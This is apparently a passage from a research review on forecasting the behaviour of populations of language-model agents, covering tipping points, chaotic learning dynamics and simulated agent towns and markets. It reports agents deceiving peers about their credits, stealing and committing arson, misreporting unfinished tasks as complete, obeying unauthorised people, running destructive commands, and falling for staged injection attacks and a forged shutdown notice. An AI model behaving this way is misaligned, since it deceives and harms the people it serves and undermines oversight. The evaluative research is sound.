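De Marzo's equation assumes that every agent sees every other agent. Baumann and Starnini dropped this assumption by placing 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on artificial social networks. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. Agents could not undo a share.

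An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on more than the proportion of its contacts who had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but if 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A response curve measured in one large group, as in De Marzo's method, therefore gave badly wrong forecasts for agents with only a few contacts. When the researchers applied the curve to the proportion of contacts, it predicted that every post would spread across every network even if very few agents shared it at first. When they applied it to the number of contacts, it predicted that the posts would hardly spread at all.

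Averaging the curves for different numbers of contacts didn't solve the problem. On networks where a few agents had very many contacts, forecasts from the averaged curve missed the final percentage of agents who shared the post by 17 to 38 points on average. Forecasts that used the curve for each agent's own number of contacts came close to the full simulations, including in predicting the point at which a post began to spread widely.

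Reaching this accuracy meant covering every case up to 155 contacts, which took about two million prompts for each of four posts, using one model and one prompt template. A developer would also need to know roughly how many contacts each agent will have, which is difficult in an open network.

Tipping points also depend on which agents interact with each other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game among up to 100,000 agents, each with a memory of five encounters. To make this practical, they used tables of how four models respond to each possible memory instead of querying the models during the simulation. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they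 were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions.

A test in which every agent can meet every other may therefore make a population look safer than it is. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the typical threshold for overturning the strong convention was 29% in a fully mixed population but 13% in a sparse network where each agent had four contacts. A sparse network doesn't always lower the threshold, which rose from 24% to 31% for Llama 3.1 70B. In two cases, the network also changed which convention won. Large fully mixed populations of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he", while the largest sparse networks always settled on "he".

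### More options, arguments and mixed models

With more than two options, a population no longer has one tipping point, so testing a convention against one rival is not enough to show that it is secure. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated the threshold for every pairing of eight conventions, using agents that remember three encounters. For one pair in a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could move it from one convention to the other, but moving it back took more than 63%. Just making a third convention available could raise or lower a threshold. In rare cases, a population that resisted a direct challenge could still be moved in stages.

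Agents can also give one another reasons. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied about 10,000 groups of agents, most with 32 members. The agents had distinct personas or expertise and exchanged short written arguments over eight rounds. Some of their ties were friendly and others unfriendly. A model from the same branch of physics as the Curie–Weiss model predicted how opinions would change on new questions better than the standard alternatives did. It also worked on kinds of network it had not been fitted to.

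Influence in these groups depended on more than how many agents held each opinion. On mathematics problems, agents with the right answer influenced others more than agents with the wrong one, and discussion made the groups more accurate on average. El and colleagues fitted their model to opinion changes observed in groups, so a developer would have to run some groups before making a forecast. Their result supports the idea that simple laws can describe agents that talk to each other, but it is weaker evidence that tests on one agent are enough to find those laws.

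Populations that mix different models remain the largest gap. Baumann and Starnini expect forecasters to need a separate response curve for each model. If every agent still sees all the others, De Marzo's equation extends easily, and an average of the models' curves, weighted by each model's share of the population, replaces the single tanh.

Suppose two models both have β = 2, but the first has a bias of 0.1 towards service A and the second has a bias of 0.3. A population made up only of the second model always returns to A. If half the agents run on each model, the extended equation has a metastable state in which about 93% of all agents use B. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that a model that passes the test among its own copies can still get stuck in a mixed population. It also assumes that each model's response is fixed, which no longer holds once agents learn from one another.

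## Limits on forecasting agents that learn from each other

De Marzo and colleagues could calculate where a population would settle because their agents always responded to the same situation in the same way. Agents that learn from the results of their actions change their responses, and a population of them may never settle.

Much of the theory comes from computer experiments in which simulated players play the same game thousands of times. These players are much simpler than agents built on language models, but the experimenters write the equations that govern them and include no randomness. If such a system is still hard to forecast, the difficulty must come from how the players interact.

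### How the simulated players learn

Each player keeps a score for every action and updates all the scores after each round:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + πᵢ(t)

Here Qᵢ(t) is the score of action i in round t, and πᵢ(t) is the payoff that action would earn on average, given how often the other players currently choose each of theirs. The player then chooses action i with probability

xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / [exp(βQ₁) + … + exp(βQ_N)]

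where N is the number of actions. The parameter α is the rate of forgetting. At α = 0 the player gives every past round equal weight, and at α = 1 only the latest round counts. At α = 0.1 a payoff loses half its weight in about seven rounds, and at α = 0.01 in about 69. The parameter β sets how sharply the player favours high scores. If one of two actions leads by two points, a player with β = 1 picks it 88% of the time and a player with β = 0.1 only 55%.

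This is a simplified version of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists have fitted to people's choices in simple games.

### Settling, cycling and chaos

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two such players learning rock–paper–scissors. In the ordinary game, players who forget nothing circle forever around the equilibrium, in which each picks every move a third of the time. The researchers changed the payoffs for ties so that one player gained slightly and the other lost the same amount. Play then stayed regular from some starting strategies but was chaotic from others, meaning that it never repeated and that two almost identical starts soon led to quite different play. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) also reports chaos in the ordinary game when three players each play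 the other two.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such games are rare exceptions. They drew random payoffs for two players with 50 actions each and kept the payoffs fixed while the players learned. Two things largely decided the result. One was the ratio α/β, which compares how fast players forget with how sharply they react. The other was the correlation between the players' payoffs, Γ. It is −1 when one player's gain is always the other's loss, 0 when the payoffs are unrelated, and positive when the players tend to gain together. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the work to positive correlations and more players. Together the two studies give this picture:

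| Payoffs | Short memory (high α/β) | Long memory (low α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ < 0) | One stable outcome | Mostly chaos |
| Unrelated (Γ near 0) | One stable outcome | Cycles common, also chaos |
| Aligned (Γ > 0) | One stable outcome | Several stable outcomes, and the start decides which |

Forgetting pulls each player back towards an even mix of actions. With little forgetting, past payoffs accumulate and drive the players away from it. If their interests are aligned, each player's success encourages the other to continue, but if their interests conflict, it gives the other a reason to change. In an exactly zero-sum game between two players, however, even slight forgetting lets them settle.

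A very small change in one parameter can turn regular behavior into chaos. In Sanders and colleagues' examples with three players, 20 actions, β = 0.05 and Γ = −0.5, the players followed a repeating cycle at α = 0.038 but became chaotic at α = 0.037. At α = 0.01, the chaos made the probability of a single action vary by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Some other runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled.

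### More players

With more players, chaos covers a wider range of conditions. For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that p players reach a single stable outcome only if

α/β > √[e(p − 1)]

where e is about 2.718. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Players | Lowest α/β at which play settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 4.95 |
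| 100 | 16.4 |

To check this theory, the researchers simulated games with opposed payoffs, starting each from 500 random points. The share of runs that settled fell from 100% when players forgot quickly to zero when they forgot slowly. The theory matched the simulations well for two players with 50 actions each. For five players with four actions each, it predicted more instability than the simulations showed, which the researchers attributed to the small number of actions. Computer memory limited the test to five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions needs a table of 100 billion payoffs, so the claim about large groups rests on calculation rather than simulation.

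It also assumes that players react more sharply to differences in payoffs as their number grows. With more opponents, each action's expected payoff averages over more combinations of their choices, so the differences between actions shrink. Sanders and colleagues raise the players' sensitivity to compensate, since otherwise everyone would choose almost at random. In a game with 20 actions, each of five players reacts about 90 times as sharply to a given difference in payoffs as each of two players would. If real agents' sensitivity stayed the same as their numbers grew, a larger group might settle more easily.

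### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly chaos spoils a forecast. Take two runs of the same system that start a tiny distance d(0) apart, and let d(t) be the distance after t rounds. The exponent is the long-run average growth rate of that gap:

λ = (1/t) ln[d(t)/d(0)], as d(0) shrinks to zero and t grows

If λ is positive, the gap grows roughly as e^(λt) for as long as it stays small. A system has one exponent for each dimension in which it can move, which makes 98 for Galla and Farmer's two players, and the largest exponent soon dominates. The forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays within an acceptable error D, is then

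T = ln[D/d(0)] / λ

Suppose λ is 0.5 per round and a forecaster initially knows every player's probabilities to within one in a million. The error reaches 0.1 after ln(100,000)/0.5, or about 23 rounds. Measuring the initial probabilities a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ln(1,000)/0.5, or about 14 rounds.

Such precision is also unrealistic. A forecaster who estimates an action's probability from 10,000 observed choices has a standard error of about 0.005 if the true probability is one half, which gives a horizon of six rounds. Reducing the error to one in a million would take 250 billion choices, and the players would have changed their strategies long before then.

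Xu and colleagues suggest estimating how far ahead forecasts can reach the required accuracy before investing in better ones. If the limit is ten days, money spent on month-ahead forecasts is wasted.

The number of dimensions matters as well as the exponent. When chaotic play has few dimensions, an observer can forecast it by finding a similar moment in the record and seeing what happened next. With many dimensions, similar moments are too rare for any reasonable amount of data to contain enough of them. Galla and Farmer conjecture, but have not proved, that this makes some games unlearnable by any method that relies on past play.

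### When averages remain predictable

A restaurant district may not need to know where each booking agent will go on Friday if it can predict how many tables the agents will fill over a year. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that this kind of long-run forecast can hold even when the agents' behavior is chaotic.

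In their game, a very large population repeatedly chooses between two services, and each service's cost rises in proportion to its use. The costs are equal when a share b of the population uses the first service. If S is the share using it now and x is one type of agent's probability of choosing it, the next round's probability x′ follows from

ln[x′/(1 − x′)] = ln[x/(1 − x)] − a(S − b)

where a is that type's learning rate. When too many agents use the first service, every type moves away from it. Slow learners reach an equilibrium. If the services have different costs for the same number of users and all the agents learn fast enough, the system is chaotic. Yet the average of S over time always converges to b.

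In the equation, each round changes the left-hand side by −a times that round's excess, S − b. After many rounds, the total change is −a times the sum of the excesses. This total stays within limits because crowding keeps pushing agents back, so the average excess must shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

But a correct forecast of the average can miss a large increase in total cost. Total cost in this game is proportional to b(1 − b) + (S − b)², so every swing away from b adds to it. Suppose b is 30% and the share using the first service alternates between 5% and 55%, as it does with identical agents when a is about 12.6. The average equals b, but total cost is 30% higher than at equilibrium.

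The guarantee also covers only agents that never forget and that choose between two options whose costs are proportional to use. If agents forget, the excesses need not cancel out, and the average can drift away from b. If a game has several stable outcomes, the average depends on which one the players reach, so it is no easier to forecast than the outcome itself. Averages can also take a long time to become reliable. Galla and Farmer found that chaotic play alternates between quiet periods and bursts of large changes in payoffs, as financial markets do, so data from a quiet month would understate the risk.

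A forecaster may also be able to predict the range of states a chaotic system visits without knowing when it will visit them. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) describes a method for estimating a game's equations from little data. The method was tested on a chaotic version of rock–paper–scissors and produced paths whose cross-sections were almost indistinguishable from those of the real paths.

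### From simulated players to language models

The players in all these experiments follow formulas, and none is a language model. Some evidence suggests that people also fail to settle. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found persistent cycles in groups of people, where equilibrium theory predicts random choices. Galla and Farmer report that experiments with people suggest an α/β of about 0.03. This is far below the two-player threshold of 1.65 for unrelated payoffs, but the estimate varies widely between games, and the games tested had few actions.

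The closest evidence for language-model agents comes from Ashery and colleagues' naming game, in which agents that were rewarded only for agreeing settled on one of several possible conventions. This result fits the table's entry for aligned payoffs, but the game did not test agents with opposed interests and long memories, for which the theory predicts chaos.

A developer could estimate α and β by showing an agent many histories and recording its choices, then check the resulting forecast by running several copies of the population from nearly the same start. The copies would diverge partly because of the models' randomness, so the developer would have to separate that noise from chaos. The formula may also fit badly, because an agent that can reason about its opponents might abandon a losing approach altogether instead of gradually lowering that approach's score. *Towards a taxonomy of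 learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even when each player had only two actions, but it leaves open whether more sophisticated learners would behave the same way.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The game stays the same in these experiments, but a new agent in a real market can change the game just by taking part. This is a form of reflexivity, in which a forecast, or the system it describes, alters the behaviour the forecast was meant to predict.

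Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that large deployments create situations for which past data are a poor guide. In one case they imagine, phantom restaurant bookings and overbooking escalate until hundreds of people are left without a table, even though every agent is meeting its own objective. The more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, which destroys the pattern. People change their habits, institutions revise their rules, and developers retrain competing agents. Trivedi and colleagues expect these reactions to grow stronger as agents become more capable.

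The mechanism is plausible, but its size will differ between markets. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 test, changes in what users asked were not the main cause of the largest errors, but the test covered only a few weeks of chat, and other companies' agents had little chance to respond.

Reactions do not always make forecasting impossible. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) studied a forecaster who repeatedly retrains on the outcomes that followed the last forecast, a situation they called performative prediction. They proved that the process converges to a stable point, where the forecast is the best one for the outcomes it produces, if

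ε < γ/s

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the forecasting model changes by one unit. The quantity γ is the least that the penalty for errors curves around its minimum, and s is the most that the penalty's slope can change as the model or the data change. When the forecast is a single number and the penalty is the squared error, γ and s are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

Suppose a service forecasts how full a restaurant district will be each Friday, and booking agents avoid evenings that look busy. If the forecast is f%, the district ends up (90 − 0.5f)% full, so ε is 0.5. A first forecast of 90% produces an occupancy of 45%. The service uses 45% as its next forecast, and occupancy is 67.5% that week and 56% the week after. Forecast and occupancy eventually converge on 60%. If the agents react more strongly and occupancy is (132 − 1.2f)%, a forecast of 60% would still come true.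 But if the service starts at 65%, occupancy goes to 54%, then 67%, 51% and 70%, and the swings grow each week. A forecaster who knew how the agents reacted could publish 60% straight away, but one who only retrained on past results would never find it.

Trivedi and colleagues' argument is compatible with this theorem, and the remaining disagreement is over how large ε is. If more capable agents provoke stronger reactions, the condition is most likely to fail for the agents people most need to forecast. The theorem also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same reaction. Agents that learn to anticipate or mislead the forecaster would violate that assumption. A company could estimate ε during a gradual release by measuring how much other agents' behaviour shifts with each expansion, though a small trial might not provoke the reactions that a large one would.

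### What past behaviour can rule out

An agent's past behaviour may not reveal what it will do in a new setting, even if nobody reacts to it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly when an observer can rule out at least one of the agent's choices.

They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to give the best result, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it learned. The observer can see its decisions and their results but not its internal model of the world. Something then fixes one condition, z, for every case. If results range from 0 to 1 and the observer knows nothing else about the case, the observer can rule out decision B if some other decision A satisfies

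P_A(z)E_A(z) > P_B(z)E_B(z) + 1 − P_B(z)

P_A(z) is how often z occurred in the past under decision A, and E_A(z) is the average result of A in those cases. The left side is the worst result the agent could expect from A, and the right side is the best it could expect from B. The gap between worst and best comes from the cases where z did not occur, because past behaviour doesn't show what the agent believes would have happened in them.

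Their example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments. Among past patients, 40% had healthy blood pressure. In that group, the first treatment always worked and the second worked half the time. Doctors now want to use the agent for patients who all take a drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. The first treatment may not be better for these patients, because the past patients with healthy blood pressure may have differed in other ways, such as fitness. The agent could expect a success rate as low as 0.4 from the first treatment and as high as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 from the second, so the observer can't rule out either choice. With the same success rates in the healthy group, the observer could rule out the second treatment only if more than two thirds of past patients had healthy blood pressure.

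Whenever the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, Bellot and colleagues can construct internal models that fit all the past behaviour equally well but lead to different choices, so more data would not help. This limit applies even to a single agent with no chaos and no measurement error.

This limit is especially severe for rare conditions. If z was equally common under both decisions, the inequality can hold only if z occurred in more than half of past cases. Suppose 1% of restaurants asked for deposits in the past, and now all restaurants do. Under these assumptions, a developer could not rule out any of the booking agent's possible responses, however many past bookings were on record.

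The theorem describes idealised agents, and language models may not meet its assumptions. An agent that sometimes acts against its own expectations would be harder to predict from its behaviour. But a developer who can inspect the agent's internal model, or run it in a simulated market where every restaurant asks for a deposit, has information that the theorem's observer lacks.

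## Simulated societies and markets of agents

A developer can use a simulated market to see how an agent handles new conditions, but only if agents behave in it roughly as they would outside it. In the song market and the naming game, each agent made one small choice at a time. Researchers have since given simulated agents money, neighbours and weeks of memory, so the results look more like real life but are harder to interpret.

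### Five towns under the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a New York startup. The town has more than 40 places to visit, including a library and a police station, and it shares New York's weather and news. Each agent has a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and keeps a diary and a record of its relationships. Agents must earn energy to stay alive, and they can pass laws at the town hall with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents' 120 or so tools include ones for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

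The team ran five copies of the town that differed only in the model behind the agents. The crime counts below come from the company's own account, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and cover successful punches, thefts and arsons:

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | Agents voted on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
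| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | All the agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | All died within seven days because they neglected to earn energy |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 | Crime rose steeply, then levelled off |

For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, a third fewer than the company's figure of 352. Both documents describe a "representative run", so even the total number of crimes is uncertain.

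The Claude world's clean record also depends on what counts as a crime. Akkil and colleagues separately looked for deception and confirmed 18 frauds there, more than in any other world. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The researchers used another language model to flag possible frauds, then checked each one against the records. Of the 28 messages the model flagged in the mixed world, they confirmed only 12. Some of the others were truthful reports of thefts and fires. Anyone who relies on such a model without checking its results could penalise agents for reporting misconduct.

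### Did the mixed world corrupt its agents?

The company claims that Claude agents were peaceful with each other but took up intimidation and theft in a world they shared with other models' agents. It concludes that safety depends on the whole ecosystem and cannot be a fixed property of one model. If that is right, testing a model on its own will miss part of the danger.

The claim is based on only two Claude agents and three crimes. The two agents took 8,168 actions between them in the mixed world, so their crime rate was 0.04%. Kade committed all three crimes, while Lovely committed none in the same surroundings.

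Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the Claude world. If the ten agents there had acted as often as these two, a crime rate of 0.04% would have produced about 15 crimes, but there were none. However, this calculation treats every action as an independent trial. Kade's crimes may all have come from one quarrel or one shortage of credits, and a second run might contain none.

It is also unclear what Kade was responding to. It may have picked up bad norms from its neighbours, as the company suggests, but it may equally have been retaliating or trying to survive in a town where most of the population died. Researchers could separate these explanations by placing Claude agents in a town where a script removes their credits at the same rate but no other agent misbehaves. If the agents still stole, their behaviour could be explained without the influence of badly behaved neighbours.

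The biggest change, however, was a fall in crime among Grok agents, from 4.6% of their actions in their own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues interpret this as restraint learned from a more law-abiding majority. The comparison is uneven, though, because the Grok world lasted only four days and its crime rate was measured while the society was collapsing.

Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the mixed world's crimes, while the third committed three crimes. The same model in the same town produced very different records, which weakens the paper's conclusion that behaviour followed the model. The paper also suggests that crime may have levelled off because the population developed some restraint, but there may just have been fewer agents left to commit crimes. Seven agents died, and Mira had cast the deciding vote for her own removal.

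### Eight more towns, with planned attacks

Emergence AI published a sequel, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. It had eight worlds, seven with one model each and an eighth with a mixture, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). The seven models were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. Barkley's Bloomberg story, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026), gives the total as seven, which matches the number of single-model worlds.

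This time the researchers also attacked the towns. On the fourth day, they sent messages offering free credits to any agent that ran some attached code. On the tenth, they forged a town hall notice saying that human lawmakers were preparing to shut the agents down. On the thirteenth, they set up a search tool that let agents read one another's private diaries. The tool was openly described as the product of a hack. According to Qubit, agents fell for the first attack even after recognising it as a fraud. Barkley reports that agents also accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number.

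These staged attacks improve on the first study. Every surviving town faced the same event on the same day, so their responses can be compared. The attacks also resemble ones that real agents face when they read email and web pages.

The finding that drew the most attention was that the agents coined their own expressions and their messages became harder for outsiders to follow. One expression, "ledger remembers who", was a reminder that the record preserves past deeds. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the full report, states that 40% of messages were unclear in the Gemini world, 35% in the GPT world and 30% in the Claude world. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* gives higher figures, near 55% for Gemini, but these appear to be peaks.

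Other language models graded the messages by judging whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of messages that human readers could not understand, although La Nación describes them that way.

Barkley reports the researchers as saying that agents tried to conceal their activities. The company's own report is more careful about the jargon, and The Insider notes the report's caveat that shared jargon doesn't prove deliberate concealment. Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London, compared the messages to James Joyce's prose and to professional slang, which insiders understand and outsiders don't. His comparison fits the evidence better than a secret code does. Slang can still hinder oversight, and Satya Nitta, who runs Emergence AI, fairly points out that people can see a conversation without understanding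 it.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of what carries over from one generation of models to the next. Grok's world died out on the fourth day in both studies, although the models were different. The GPT-5-mini world had died out within a week, but the GPT-5.5 world survived. Nitta told La Nación that his team had assumed more capable models would be safer, and that the gap between capability and safety surprised him most. Their assumption was a kind of forecast, and it appears to have failed, but nobody had recorded it in a form that could be scored.

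### How much the towns can prove

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration of the first study "several times" and that the general outcome was the same each time, although the numbers varied, but it reports only one run per world. Without the other runs, a reader can't tell whether Gemini's 683 crimes might have been 300 or 1,200, or how often the mixed town ended with three survivors. Having ten agents in a town does not make up for this, because they all respond to the same events, so the sample size for a question about towns is the number of towns.

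Suppose a condition gives the same outcome in every run. The table shows how common a different outcome could still be, at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Runs, all with the same outcome | Highest plausible chance of a different outcome next time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If "several" means three or five runs, they are weak evidence that the next Claude town would be peaceful. They are better evidence of large differences between models, because if the models behaved alike, it would be unlikely for every Claude run to be calm and every Grok run to collapse.

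The setting also puts agents under more pressure to misbehave than most office software is under, because they must earn energy or die and have a tool for theft. The commentator aigovernancelead, in a newsletter post also called *Emergence World*, praised the study as a genuine advance but listed its engineered tools and incentives among its limits, along with its small scale and the lack of an independent audit. Still, every agent had the same temptations, and ten Claude agents set no fires. Researchers can therefore use the design to compare how models respond to temptation, but not to estimate how often agents would commit such acts in a job that doesn't tempt them.

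Words such as "crime" and "democracy" make these simulations sound more dramatic. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks readers to examine whether ideas borrowed from human life, such as self-organisation and collective intelligence, are valid for groups of agents. Akkil and colleagues concede that their measures only imperfectly capture the social ideas they are named after. A 98% vote in favour might reflect consensus, or it might occur because the voters are ten copies of one model.

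Emergence AI has a financial interest in the problem it reports, because it would like to sell the solution. According to Verdict, the company builds autonomous agents for businesses and the software that coordinates them. Nitta argues that "no amount of model-level guardrails" will keep such systems predictable. He recommends a "neuroformal" approach, which adds a separate layer of software that uses mathematically verified rules to check whether an action is allowed before the agent can carry it out.

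The company argues that short tests resemble exams and can't reveal habits that take weeks to form. That is true of some habits. A hard limit on what an agent can do is also sound engineering, since an agent without access to an arson tool can't burn anything down, whatever its neighbours tell it.

But neither study, as reported, compares towns with and without such a layer, so they offer no evidence that it works. The Claude world also seems to count against Nitta's "no amount", since it went 15 days without a recorded crime with only rules and training. Its 18 frauds were ordinary messages, which a lock on the dangerous tools would not have stopped. Nitta's general case may well be right, but these experiments don't establish it. Akkil and colleagues describe their results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models.

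### A market with a known best answer

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) gives agents less freedom and is easier to score. Some agents act for consumers and others for businesses. The consumers' agents search for a suitable business, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Because the researchers invented all the consumers and businesses, they know what each consumer wants and can work out which purchase would have been best. They can then measure welfare, roughly how much better off the trades leave people, and compare it with the highest possible welfare.

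The experiments varied the underlying model, how well the search tool worked, and the size of the market. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when search was ideal, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

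For the booking agents, this would mean that a restaurant gains more from a fast reply than from good food. Restaurants would start paying for faster software, which wouldn't improve customers' meals. Unlike the upheavals in the Emergence towns, developers can plan for this distortion because it favors fast replies with every model.

The bias may be easier to fix than it seems from the result. The booking service could collect all the offers for a minute and show them to the agent in random order. An agent might still favour whatever came first on the list, but restaurants could no longer get that position by replying quickly. Researchers could use the simulator to test whether this would bring welfare back up.

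Microsoft has an interest in the results because it also sells AI agents, but its findings are unflattering to them, and it has released the simulator for others to use. The simulation's weakness is that invented customers have clear preferences. A real diner may not know what she wants until she sees the menu, and a real restaurant owner may change the prices after a bad week. The simulation is better evidence about how agents choose between offers than about how much anyone would gain from a real market run by them.

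### Live agents with real accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents in a live laboratory environment rather than an invented town. The agents had lasting memory, email, accounts on the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases.

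Some failures involved one agent and one person. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Other failures occurred between agents, or would matter most between them. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Agents were also open to impersonation, which is a serious weakness in any group whose members act on each other's messages. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A person might notice that, but an agent waiting for the result would probably carry on with the next step.

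The study is stronger evidence than the simulated towns that these failures can happen, because the agents had ordinary tools that businesses already give their agents, and nobody had to add a harmful action such as arson. But the researchers were looking for failures, and some of them were trying to cause them. They picked eleven cases to report and also described some attacks that failed. The results are therefore a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use, as with hostile prompts for a chatbot, though developers can use the cases as a list of things to test for. The study also had no replicate worlds, so if an unsafe habit spread from agent to agent once, we don't know whether it would spread again.

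### What would validate a simulation

The best check is a forecast recorded before the result is known. Akkil and colleagues say that early warning looks achievable because their worlds had diverged within the first week. Their company is more pessimistic in its own summary, saying that agent societies collapse so suddenly that monitoring and intervention may come too late. Both claims are based on worlds whose endings the researchers already knew. With five worlds and five different endings, almost any early measurement would appear to have predicted something.

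New runs could settle whether early records help predict a town's outcome. The researchers could fix in advance a rule that turns the first five days of records into a probability that more than half the agents will survive to day 15, then apply it to, say, 40 new towns and score it with the Brier score. The rule would have to beat two simple baselines, one predicting that every town will end as earlier towns with the same model did, and the other predicting that whatever happened on day five will continue. If it did no better, the operator would learn nothing new from the early records.

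This and almost everything else require repeated runs. They cost more here than in the song market, because the sequel's agents acted for 16 days, while each song-market agent answered only two prompts. A developer may not be able to afford 59 towns per model. Shorter runs or fewer tools would reduce the cost, provided the cheaper version behaves the same way as a few full-length runs. Live news is another obstacle, since agents in a town that starts next month will read different headlines, but Akkil and colleagues say that users can switch it off.

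A simulation may predict its own reruns perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Only a comparison with a real deployment can show whether it is, as OpenAI's check of its forecasts against live traffic did for chat. Magentic Marketplace would be fairly easy to test this way. A company running real shopping agents could record how often the first offer wins and compare that with the simulator's figure for the same model. The Emergence towns have no obvious counterpart, since no business runs ten agents that vote, starve and commit arson. The closest test would be of a narrower claim, for example that a model which lies about its credits in the town will also misstate its budget when it negotiates for a real customer. If that held across several models, the town would be a useful instrument despite not resembling a real deployment.

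### From simulation to a small pilot

A developer with a decision to make next month can't wait for all this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) offer a practical compromise in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, written with support from the Australian government. They accept that nobody can fully assess a multi-agent system before it is in use, so they recommend testing in stages that gradually expose more people and property to possible harm.

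Their standard is validity, which includes whether a test measures what it claims to measure, gives consistent results and agrees with what happens in practice. Confidence should grow as simulations, records of real behaviour, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attacks support the same conclusion, since they don't expect any one method to meet the standard.

The report also lists six kinds of failure for testers to look for: errors that spread between agents, shared blind spots, conformity, clashing goals, messages that get lost or go round in circles, and agents that misjudge what the others know or want.

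A company with booking agents might first test them in simulated evenings where some restaurants demand deposits and others send false confirmations. Next, the agents could read real requests and propose bookings that nobody acts on, while staff compare the proposals with what they would have done themselves. The agents could then make real bookings for 50 customers, with a person approving each one, and later for 500 without approval. Before each stage, the company would write down the rate of double bookings it expects, and it would expand only if the actual rate was close to the forecast. This adds a written forecast to the Gradient Institute's stages, and it would build a record of how far the company's simulations can be trusted.

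Reid and colleagues leave the stopping rule to each organisation, because an acceptable failure rate depends on how serious a failure would be. That is reasonable, but a company under pressure could set a rule that lets it pass every stage. A small pilot can also miss rare failures.

The more serious limit is that the report deliberately covers only "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. The booking company can stage the release of its own agents, but the restaurants' agents belong to other firms, which may change them halfway through the pilot or send agents that nobody has tested.

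## Moltbook, an open population of agents

Moltbook is a social network whose participants are AI agents belonging to thousands of people, so no single organisation can test the whole population in stages. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts, and vote them up or down. People are only supposed to watch. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired the site in March.

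### Who runs the agents

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each owner writes a file describing the agent's personality, and Moltbook supplies another that explains how to use the site and suggests topics. At launch, an agent typically woke every four hours or more, browsed the site, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant again. Its owner could also tell it to post at any time.

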